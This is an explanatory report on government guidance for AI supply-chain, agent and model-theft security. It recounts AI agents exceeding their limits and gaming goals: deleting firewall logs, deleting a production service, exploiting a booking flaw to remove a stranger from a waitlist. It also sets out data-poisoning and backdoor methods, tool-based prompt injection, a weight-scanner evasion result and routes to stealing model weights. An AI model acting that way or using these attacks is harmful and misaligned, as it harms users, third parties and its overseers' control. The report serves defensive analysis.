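For web data, the agencies draw heavily on *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), who studied how an attacker could get bad data into a large public dataset. Earlier research had mostly assumed that an attacker could do this.

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domains expire after the list is made. Anyone who buys an expired domain can serve a different picture under the old caption, so the user receives something the curator never saw. Researchers call this split-view poisoning. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images.

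To find out whether people still downloaded such lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but served no images to anyone. To test the attack, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image in 60% of cases.

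Hashes catch this attack. The curator publishes a hash of each image when listing it, and the user's software discards any download that doesn't match. Six of the datasets adopted hashes after the researchers reported the problem. But the check also discards images that have changed harmlessly since they were listed. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably just been resized or re-encoded. A user who followed the agencies' advice to discard every mismatch would have lost about 62% of the surviving images, and the data sheet does not mention this drawback. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a different image that still matches.

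Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but AI developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia takes twice a month in a predictable order. If an attacker edits a page just before its turn, the edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict an article's turn to within about half an hour. They estimated that such "frontrunning" could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, ignoring practical obstacles such as limits on editing. Wikipedia could take its snapshots in random order, or delay releasing each one while moderators review recent edits. A one-day delay would let moderators catch about 90% of the bad edits that they eventually undo, compared with 50% with a five-minute delay.

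Neither remedy works for text that a program collects from the open web, because that text has no trusted original to hash and no moderator to wait for. The agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many sites. They advise organisations that can't vet web-crawled data not to use it for now. Followed strictly, that advice would leave an operator few language models to choose from. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents available for one modern training collection, Dolma 3.

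Agreement between sites may not be much protection either, since an attacker can post the same text in many places. Graf and colleagues studied automated comments on public web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. They then inserted test comments into saved copies and ran these through the usual software for extracting and filtering text. About 72% of the comments remained after extraction, and 5.5% of those remained after filtering. An attacker could therefore expect to get a comment into the training data through about 0.13% of the pages in a crawl. To get 250 comments through, the attacker would have to target between 100,000 and a million pages, which is feasible with automation.

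### How much poison is enough?

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to poison a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models safer because they train on more text.

The team, which included the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The researchers then measured how much less predictable the models' text became after the trigger, on a scale where an increase of 50 means noticeable nonsense. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every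 size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

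These results undermine one of the data sheet's recommendations. Five months earlier, NSA and its partners had advised developers to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples, so that the model "forgets" them. They said this works if the poisoned samples are few, and only during training. In the experiments, mixing in more clean data did not stop a few hundred poisoned documents from creating a backdoor. Further training on clean data after the poisoning did weaken a backdoor, but slowly and unevenly. The supply chain sheet does not repeat the advice.

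The advice makes more sense for poison that lowers a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with different shares of random poison and found that the damage roughly followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, Δ is the relative increase in the model's perplexity (its uncertainty about the next word) on clean text, and C and a depend on the model and the stage of training. Since the share matters here, diluting the poison should reduce the harm.

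Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* for models that run commands on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data with documents stating, in ordinary prose, that a certain trigger calls for a certain command. The command downloads and runs an attacker-controlled script. They then put each model through three rounds of training on clean data. When the trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion.

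This attack needed far more than 250 documents, since a share of 0.1% meant about 500,000. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a different trigger (a rare string of characters), the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts. So it is well established that a small, near-constant number of documents can teach a model simple behaviour such as producing gibberish, but not more complicated actions. The researchers expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, though they could not afford to train one.

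Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. They planted a preference for one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models roughly ten times larger kept less than 15%. One possible explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning affects a general preference but not a response to a rare trigger.

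These are all laboratory results. The supply chain sheet claims that adversaries "are already poisoning AI training data" and cites joint reporting on AI data security, apparently the 2025 sheet, which names no incidents. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of purchased domains in two datasets and found no attack. There is good evidence that poisoning is feasible, but very little public evidence that anyone has poisoned a major model.

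### The six parts of the supply chain

The supply chain sheet divides an AI system into six components. For most of the risks, it gives a "key question" that a buyer can ask a vendor, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?"

| Component | Main risks | Main checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Bias and errors; poisoning; attackers extracting training data from the model | Quarantine and automated tests; trusted sources; hashes and signatures; removing sensitive details |
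| Models | Malicious code in the model file; backdoors; malware hidden in the weights; inputs designed to evade detection | Safe file formats; a register of approved versions; performance tests; scanners |
| Software | Flaws in AI libraries; malicious packages with familiar-looking names | Signatures; malware scans; a list of components; security updates |
| Infrastructure | New protocols between machines that complicate routing and firewalls | Divided networks; separate networks for administration; logging |
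| Hardware | Flaws in the drivers and firmware of AI chips | Signed drivers and firmware; verified start-up |
| Third-party services | A supplier's poor security; resources shared with its other customers; unclear responsibilities | Assessing vendors; audit rights and limits on data use in contracts |

The agencies acknowledge that their advice on software, infrastructure and hardware is mostly conventional. They mention a 2024 case in which users of a compromised AI library installed cryptocurrency mining malware. The same thing could have happened with any popular software library.

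Malicious code in model files is a more unusual risk. According to NCSC-NZ and its partners, people continue to upload such files to popular sharing sites without the sites' security checks flagging them. Using a format that stores only weights and cannot execute code addresses this risk. The agencies say that such formats rarely have significant downsides, so this recommendation probably offers the most benefit relative to its drawbacks of any in the sheet. These formats don't protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

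The 2026 revision added advice to quarantine outside data and test model performance, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). Organisations should keep outside data on isolated machines, scan it for malicious content and poisoning, and only then move it to their internal systems. This works well for malware but less well for poison written as ordinary prose, like that of Hu and colleagues, because a scanner has very little to detect.

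### What an AI bill of materials lists

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so when someone discovers a flaw in a library, users can check whether their software includes that library. An AI bill of materials applies the same idea to models.

NCSC-NZ and the other agencies tell organisations to require and maintain both kinds of list, or equivalent documentation. They expect the AI version to include a model's training data sources and known limitations. For the parts maker's document assistant, it might name the original language model and its version, the datasets the vendor used for fine-tuning, and the kinds of question the assistant answers badly. The sheet describes AI bills of materials as "emerging". It links to one existing format, CycloneDX, but doesn't prescribe any fields.

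Such a list names the data's sources but not their contents. If the poison in Hu and colleagues' experiment had arrived through a public web crawl, the list for the poisoned model would have been accurate and identical to the list for a clean one. The supplier also compiles the list, so it can include only what the supplier knows.

The list is more useful once researchers find that a dataset was poisoned, because a company with good records can quickly tell which of its models are affected instead of asking every vendor and waiting for answers.

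### What an operator can do without the training data

The parts maker can apply all ten of the data sheet's recommendations to its own data, including the archive the assistant searches and any documents used for fine-tuning. This is worth doing carefully because a few bad examples can be enough to cause harm in fine-tuning too.

The company can also check any model file it downloads. With only the file and some discipline, it can verify hashes and signatures, require safe formats, test the model in isolation and keep a register of approved versions. If the company uses a model on somebody else's servers, it has no file to check and must rely on its contract.

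An organization that uses another developer's model can only ask for assurances about its training data. NSA and its partners say that developers should certify that their data "did not contain any known compromised data", and that customers should strongly consider requiring this formally. Because the certificate covers only "known" compromises, a developer who never looked for poisoned data could sign it honestly. The agencies call filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor". Ideally, they want developers to provide evidence that their filters work, such as test results. This would be worth more than a certificate. A large customer may be able to get such evidence, but a small company that downloads a free model has nobody to ask.

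An operator can't follow several other recommendations. It can't remove suspicious records from data it has never seen, or add clean data to a training run that has finished. The supply chain sheet also suggests reproducible builds, in which users put a model together from its components and compare the result with the published one. For a large language model, that would mean repeating the training. An operator can compare the answers of several models, but models trained on the same web crawl could share a backdoor.

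Performance tests are practical and catch drift or general damage, but they are poor at finding backdoors. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The agencies also recommend pruning or fine-tuning a model before use to disrupt anything hidden in it, but in the same experiments the backdoor survived three rounds of training on clean data almost intact.

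An operator that has a model's weights can scan them for backdoor triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner identified 36 of 41 models that had a simple type of backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner relies on poisoned models reproducing traces of their poisoned training data when they generate text freely, which doesn't always happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner on a different backdoor, in which only one of 512 generated texts was relevant.

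Another method examines the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. When the attacker knew about the test and trained the model to evade it, the method failed every time. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for auditors who have a model's weights but not its training data, treats detection under these conditions as an open problem. A scan is still worthwhile because it may catch a careless attacker, but a clean result is weak evidence that the model is safe.

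The remaining option is to limit what a backdoor could do. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than cleaning the data, because the model must eventually issue a command, whatever the trigger is, and other software can inspect or block that command before it runs. For an assistant that only finds and summarises documents, the parts maker can withhold the ability to run commands.

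## What do they advise when AI can act on other systems?

Unlike the parts maker's document assistant, an AI agent has to run commands to do its job. It uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, so its operator has to give it some power to act and worry about how it will use that power.

The main guidance on AI that can act on other systems is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with the NSA, CISA and the British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber centres. It came out on 30 April 2026 in the United States and on 1 May in Australia and New Zealand. One narrower document covers a protocol that connects agents to tools, and another covers AI in industrial equipment.

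The six agencies' guidance mainly covers agents built on a language model. These agents combine the model with tools, outside data, memory and a way of planning, and some can create other agents to do part of the work. Each component gives attackers another way to compromise the agent. For example, if an agent monitors a mailbox, a phishing email with hidden instructions could make it download malware.

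### Five groups of risk

Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task needs. The agencies' examples include a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Excess access can also spread between agents. If agent A trusts everything it receives from agent B, whoever controls B can influence A. An attacker may also steal an agent's secret key and use it to impersonate the agent, which is easier if several agents share one key or nobody ever changes the key.

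Design and configuration risks come from mistakes in how people set up the system. In one scenario, a company that uses an agent to handle customer support tickets adds an outside scheduling component without reviewing what the component can access. The system checks permissions only at start-up and stores the result, so the permissions still work after an attacker takes over the component. Nothing separates the support agent from the billing and refund agents, so the attacker gets into those too.

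Behaviour risks can arise without any attacker. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they cause restarts. This is specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The agencies also count misleading people and behaving differently during tests as behaviour risks. In their main example, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The insider has no authority over those logs, but the agent has write access to the whole file system, so it deletes them.

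Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside data. If one agent makes up a fact, the next may treat it as true. Agents can also hand an ambiguous task back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Models choose tools partly by their descriptions, and they pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. An attacker can exploit this, or publish a malicious tool under a name that resembles a legitimate one.

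Accountability risks arise when nobody can find out why something went wrong. For example, a mistaken payment may result from small decisions by a planning agent, a retrieval agent and an execution agent. Investigators may be unable to reproduce the error because the same prompt can lead to a different action next time. The logs may also be too long and repetitive to help much.

The groups overlap. The support scenario, for instance, involves both excess privilege and poor configuration. The behaviour group is the most important addition to the older handbooks, which dealt mainly with attackers and contained little about agents that cause harm while trying to do their job.

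### How one bad tool takes over a procurement agent

The agencies illustrate privilege risks with an agent that approves purchases and corresponds with suppliers. For convenience, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. These actions trigger no alerts, and the logs record them as a trusted agent's normal work.

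Suppose an agent with access to a financial system uses a tool that only looks up suppliers' addresses. If the tool returns an address followed by an instruction to approve an invoice, the agent may use its own access to approve the invoice, even though the tool never had permission to make payments. This is prompt injection, and the agent is the "confused deputy" described in the NCSC post.

ASD's ACSC and its co-authors do not specify which of their controls would stop which step. The table shows one way to match them.

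| Step in the attack | Recommended control | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts | Least privilege, with separate agents for reading, coordinating and acting | The agent that reads the tool's answers cannot pay anyone |
| The organisation reviews permissions only at deployment | A check of identity and permission at every call, and credentials that expire after the job | Old permissions stop working |
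| An attacker compromises a minor tool | A list of approved tools and versions, and checks on what tools return | The system blocks an altered version, or may catch the hidden order |
| Other agents rely on the procurement agent's output | Authenticated messages and controls at each handoff | A false approval does not spread automatically |
| The agent changes contracts and approves payments | Human approval for high-impact actions | An employee sees the payment before it goes out |
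| The logs look legitimate | Logs that the agent cannot alter, with a record of the tools it used and what they returned | Investigators can trace the payment to the tool |

Some of these controls give less protection than they appear to. A separate cryptographic identity for each agent stops an outsider from posing as the procurement agent, but in this attack the real agent makes the requests with valid credentials. Checking every call doesn't help either if the check covers only whether the agent is allowed to approve payments, since this agent is. The check also has to cover where the request came from. It would do so under the NCSC post's rule that a model should drop to the privileges of whoever supplied the text it is processing.

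Splitting up the agent and requiring human approval protect the organisation best, since both work even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. They also bring back some of the friction the organisation wanted to avoid. An employee who has to confirm 300 routine purchases a day will probably stop reading them. It would make more sense to require approval for large sums, new bank details and changes to contracts. The agencies similarly suggest that organisations classify actions by their likelihood, potential impact and reversibility. They also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

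### What to do at each stage

The guidance contains more than 100 recommendations for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. It does not rank them, so the earlier complaint about the handbooks applies here too.

At the design stage, developers should give each agent its own identity with its own keys or certificates, so that the agent and any service it calls can verify each other's identity before exchanging data. The organisation should keep a registry of its agents, deny access to any agent or key not listed in it, and regularly compare it with the agents that are actually running. Developers should also build in points where a person can watch, interrupt or approve an agent's work, or reverse it afterwards.

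The agencies want developers to test agents during development at several levels of autonomy and with different tools, because an agent that is harmless without web access may be harmful with it. Agents should never be able to change their own privileges. If one agent delegates a task to another, the delegation should expire. Developers should also make it possible to restore an earlier version of an agent when its behaviour becomes unpredictable.

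The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve actions with high stakes. The recommendation does not require the agents to run on different models. If they all run on the same one, their approval is doubtful protection, because a hidden instruction that fools one agent will probably fool the others.

At deployment, operators should begin by giving the agent little access and autonomy. They should extend both as they learn the agent's limitations, and take them back after failures. An agent that is uncertain should stop and refer the matter to a person. The agent should have no write access to its logs.

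The agencies advise giving a running agent credentials for a privileged action only when it needs them, with a central service checking each request. Operators should log the agent's tool calls, decisions and reasoning, and check whether its actions match its stated intentions. They should also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which would have stopped the patching agent in the earlier example.

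A company can roll back a database or an agent to an earlier version, but it cannot unsend an email and may not get a payment back. This is why the agencies insist on human approval mainly for actions that are hard to reverse.

A more serious problem with gradually widening an agent's autonomy is that operators need a reliable way to test whether it is ready for more access. The agencies admit that current evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, and they say the resulting gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Operators who follow their advice will therefore have to rely largely on the agent's record, which is weak evidence of how it would respond to an attack it hasn't faced.

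### The protocol that connects agents to tools

In May 2026 the NSA published a sheet on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a message format that many agents use to reach their tools. Anthropic released the protocol as open source in November 2024. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among the products that have adopted it.

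NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) explains the protocol with an assistant that plans a trip abroad:

1. The user types a short request.
2. The model works out what information it needs, such as flights and visa rules, and writes structured requests for it.
3. A client library turns these requests into MCP messages.
4. An MCP server matches each message to a registered tool.
5. The tool does the work, and the result goes back to the user by the same route.

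The protocol standardises these messages but leaves most of the security to whoever builds the client or server. The NSA identifies several gaps:

- Authorisation is optional, and many implementations have no authentication at all.
- A client and server have no standard way to agree on role-based permissions when they connect, so it is hard to enforce limits such as letting a tool read records but not delete them.
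- The core specification does not require access tokens to expire, so a thief may be able to reuse a stolen one.
- A server can often change what it does after the user has approved it, without asking again.
- The specification has only basic guidance on logging, and many servers record little or nothing.

The protocol's own documentation acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

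The NSA cites a case from the security company Invariant Labs in which researchers attacked an assistant connected to two MCP servers, a trusted one for WhatsApp and a malicious one. The malicious server gave its tool a harmless description at installation and replaced it with a malicious instruction after the second use. The model read the new description and exposed the user's WhatsApp messages without notifying the user or getting approval. In another case, the MCP server for GitHub, where programmers store code, gave tools access to all of a user's repositories, so a compromised tool could copy material from a private repository into a public one.

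Other flaws were more conventional. Before version 0.14.1 fixed the problem, MCP-Inspector, a program for testing servers, accepted unverified input that let attackers run their own code. The NSA groups problems that people have "identified and/or exploited", so its cases are better evidence that these attacks work than that they are common.

The NSA makes nine recommendations:

1. Choose MCP projects that somebody still maintains, and audit their code if possible.
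2. Keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data, and process private data on a local server.
3. Check that every input has the expected format, size and context.
4. Run each tool in a sandbox with only the access it needs.
5. Sign messages and give them an expiry time.
6. Treat the output of each tool as untrusted input to the next.
7. Log every call, including its parameters and the identities involved.
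8. Keep an inventory of MCP software and install security fixes.
9. Scan the organisation's network for open, vulnerable or unauthorised MCP servers.

An operator can put most of these into practice with ordinary security software such as proxies and sandboxes. Signatures are harder because they extend the protocol, so the software at both ends has to support them. Keeping the two servers apart would have stopped the WhatsApp attack, but signatures wouldn't have, since the malicious server could have signed its own messages.

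None of the nine items directly calls for new approval when a server changes a tool's description, although the NSA describes this problem. A client could handle it fairly easily by storing a hash of the approved description and asking the user to approve again if the description changes.

### When AI controls physical equipment

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. CISA wrote it with Australia's signals directorate and seven other bodies, including the German and Dutch cyber agencies. It advises operators to understand AI, decide whether the site needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

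The agencies are stricter about industrial systems because mistakes there can injure people. Some of the damage, such as a flood below a dam, can't be undone the way a company can restore a file that an office agent deleted. Some industrial processes also need a response faster than an AI system can give one. Models may become less accurate as the plant changes, and language models sometimes invent facts. CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

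The agencies see uses for predictive models, which learn patterns from sensor data and can work close to the machinery to spot early signs of a fault. They say language models mostly belong on the business network, where the models can analyse data exported from the plant. They prefer a "push-based" design, in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in, so an attacker who takes over the AI system doesn't automatically get a route into the plant.

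In the agencies' fictional example, a company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It wants to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and it requires false alarms to be rare. But when few generators fail, even a low error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose the company checks 1,000 generators and five are about to fail. If the model catches all five but also flags 2% of the healthy ones, staff get about 25 alarms, of which 20 are false. They may start to ignore alarms, even though the model is right about 98% of the generators. The agencies therefore advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of real faults.

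CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews or approves actions. Staff may not have time to check AI's control of a running process, as they would with a maintenance forecast, and the guidance warns that problems can escalate before staff notice them. If AI does update the control logic, operators should use safety thresholds or independent sensors to trigger human intervention.

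Every process that uses AI needs a way to switch back to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance what level of performance or safety triggers the switch, and should be able to turn off AI features that vendors build into their equipment. Manual control works only if staff still know how to run the plant, and reliance on AI can erode that skill. The agencies recommend training people to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or what they observe themselves.

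### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The most contentious advice in the agentic guidance is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A few paragraphs earlier, the guidance states that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence and critical infrastructure.

The six agencies probably mean the limit to low-risk tasks as a starting point, although they worded it as a rule. In their conclusion, they ask organisations to begin with low-risk tasks. In July, ASD (2026) likewise described lower-risk uses as the first step, before organisations expand an agent's autonomy and privileges. Taken literally, the limit would also make some of the other advice unnecessary, because an agent that does only low-risk work has no high-stakes actions for a human to approve. The agencies don't define "low-risk".

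Many everyday uses of agents fit the rule. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) mentions Australian organisations that use them to book appointments, check stock and draft emails. The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, goes much further. The NSA is one of the department's combat support agencies (NSA, 2026).

*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the department's staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks in spring 2026, using a tool that requires no programming. By June, the department's digital and AI office was counting "hundreds of thousands" (CDAO, 2026). Popular agents draft reports that a person is supposed to review before submitting. This is fairly low-risk if the person actually reads the draft.

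Agents sometimes handle sensitive data. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* promotes agents that turn images containing controlled unclassified information into memos. This information isn't classified but still needs protection, and the NSA's MCP sheet lists it as an example of sensitive data. In September, Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* that the department also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks. The article doesn't say whether agents will follow.

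Army Cyber Command uses AI agents for more than office work. According to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the agents trained in a sandbox and now do some work in the Army's part of the defence department's live network. People check and retrain them between tasks, and the command loosens their restrictions step by step. It is closely following the advice on gradual autonomy but ignoring the limit on sensitive tasks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that so far no agent had strayed. This is encouraging, but he is describing his own programme, and the task force that builds the agents began only in April.

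Agents are also moving into combat planning. The Department of War (2026) included an "Agent Network" in its January AI strategy to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Bordoloi (2026) reported in *Department of Defense Launches AI Agent Network to Accelerate Military Intelligence* that the department had launched the project with its Pacific, Southern and European commands by July. This work isn't low-risk, even if commanders make every final decision.

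Defence officials argue that caution is also dangerous. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the department's AI office, told a conference that the military is in a race and cannot take five to ten years to adopt something new. Army officials say that adversaries already use AI agents against the United States. The agencies accept part of this argument. The Five Eyes statement of June 2026 urged defenders to use AI, and in July ASD called agents a potential "force multiplier" for them. But an agent that defends a network needs access to sensitive systems, so an organisation can't fully follow this advice and also obey the rule.

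Supporters of the limit can point to failures in ordinary companies. Breaking Defense describes a case, first reported by the Financial Times, in which an Amazon agent called Kiro reportedly chose to upgrade a service by deleting it and starting again. It didn't need a human's permission, and the outage lasted 13 hours. Defence officials reply that their platform has formal authorisation to handle unclassified information and that their testers are working hard on safety. But that authorisation is mainly evidence that the platform protects information. It is weaker evidence that an agent will choose sensible actions, which the six agencies say nobody can yet test reliably.

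The limit is most useful to organisations that cannot supervise their agents closely, probably most of them. Army Cyber Command can assign people to check an agent's work, but the parts maker has only one security engineer. For organisations with more staff, it would be more practical to base limits on what an agent can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions, as the rest of the guidance does.

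### The gym booking

In August 2026 an AI agent caused harm during a task that almost anyone would call low-risk, booking a popular gym class for an Australian user. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude model through a platform called OpenClaw, and nobody told it to exploit a security flaw, according to AUSCERT's *Week in review* (2026). But it found one and booked classes months beyond the system's normal limit. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that when the user asked the agent to move him up a waiting list, it discovered that the system let one customer cancel another's place, and it removed a stranger from the list.

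The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) responded on 11 August, the day after ABC News reported the incident. ASD (2026) called the incident specification gaming and, using the agentic guidance's categories, classified it under goal misalignment and unintended behaviour. It noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. ASD advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad access, and to review and approve their actions, especially when those actions might affect other people or outside services.

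The advice to keep to low-risk tasks would not have prevented this, because booking a gym class is low-risk. Least privilege on the user's side might not have helped much either, since the agent needed access to the booking system to do its job, and the gym's own software let it cancel another customer's place. Human approval could have worked, but only if the agent had told the user it would cancel that place, rather than just asking whether to move him up the list.

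ASD also had advice for companies that run online services, since agents may find and exploit flaws in those services quickly and on a large scale. It told software developers to scan their products for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. For the gym, proper authentication would mean checking that whoever cancels a booking is the customer who made it or a member of staff.

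## What do they say about theft of advanced models?

The agencies have published much less about theft than about agents. In their 2024 sheet, they told operators to keep weights in an isolated vault that two people have to open together, but this advice was meant for organisations that run somebody else's model. The weights most worth stealing belong to the few companies that train frontier models, the most capable of their time. In December 2025, Congress ordered the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by foreign states. A year later, no public version was known.

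### Why a state would want weights or training methods

Whoever copies a model's weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A developer can also refuse a customer's requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this once a thief is running the model. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly.

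Unreleased models may be a better target for thieves than public ones. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, calls the theft of unreleased models the real risk to US interests.

A state might also want to steal training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. A good method can stay useful after a stolen model is out of date, because it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Methods are also harder to guard than model weights. The weights of a frontier model can fill terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file, but a method may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation.

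The main defence is to divide up the research so that few people know a complete method. This is hard for companies whose researchers are used to discussing their work. Against the most capable states, a company might also need isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Staff are an obvious route for this kind of theft. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

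### How an intelligence service differs from a criminal

Ordinary company security works largely because most attackers want an easy target and move on if a company is hard to break into. But an intelligence service may want one particular company's model, and it can keep trying for years.

RAND interviewed about 30 specialists and listed 38 ways to access a model's weights. Many are familiar, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing or blackmailing employees, getting an agent hired and picking up electromagnetic signals from a computer. The specialists judged eight of the 38 to be probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states.

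States also collect zero-days, flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about. Companies sometimes estimate their security by what it would cost to break in, for example $500,000 for a flaw in a web browser. This overstates their security against a state that already has the flaw, because using it again costs very little. Installing updates doesn't help either, because no update exists for the flaw. A company facing such an attacker has to assume that some of its defences will fail and that some of its employees may be working for the attacker.

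The public record probably understates the threat. Several of RAND's national security interviewees said the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is plausible, but it means outsiders have to take much of the threat assessment on trust.

### From the "AI Security Playbook" to section 6601

In June 2025 members of both parties introduced a House bill, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which would have required the NSA's AI Security Center to write an "AI Security Playbook" for guarding against theft. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate version, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill*.

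Congress enacted a shorter provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), in the annual defence act on 18 December 2025. It amends the law that established the centre.

| | House bill | Senate bill | Section 6601 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology to protect | Advanced AI whose theft would gravely threaten national security | The same | AI technologies in general, with a focus on advanced ones |
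| Attackers | States and other highly resourced actors | The same | "Nation-state adversaries" |
| Protection of weights and vetting of staff | Only in the plan for a hypothetical government-run project | Required topics | Not mentioned |
| Security levels that would need government involvement | Required topic | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Consulting AI developers | Required | Required | Optional |
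| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |
| Form | Unclassified guidelines, with an optional classified annex | Unclassified best practices, with an optional classified annex | Unclassified or classified |

Both bills also required a public version of the final report. Under section 6601, the director "shall publish" the guidance to agencies, researchers and companies as the director sees fit, and may do so at a classified level. The director could therefore give it only to a few companies whose staff hold security clearances.

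There is good reason to keep some of the guidance secret, because a detailed list of weaknesses in AI data centres would help intelligence services that want to break into them. But secret guidance can't reach a small developer or supplier without cleared staff, and independent experts can't point out its mistakes. The bills dealt with this by separating public advice from a classified annex. The NSA can still divide its guidance that way, but the law doesn't require it.

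The final text also leaves "technology theft" undefined, though Section 6601 requires guidance against it. Both bills counted the "exploitation of public interfaces" as technology theft, which would seem to include distillation.

### Has the NSA published the guidance?

No AI publication in a July 2026 NSA listing dealt with theft of models, and the distillation advisory that followed in September isn't a guide to protecting weights. The March 2026 supply chain sheet touches on part of what Congress asked for by law, but Australia's signals directorate wrote the sheet's first version before that law existed.

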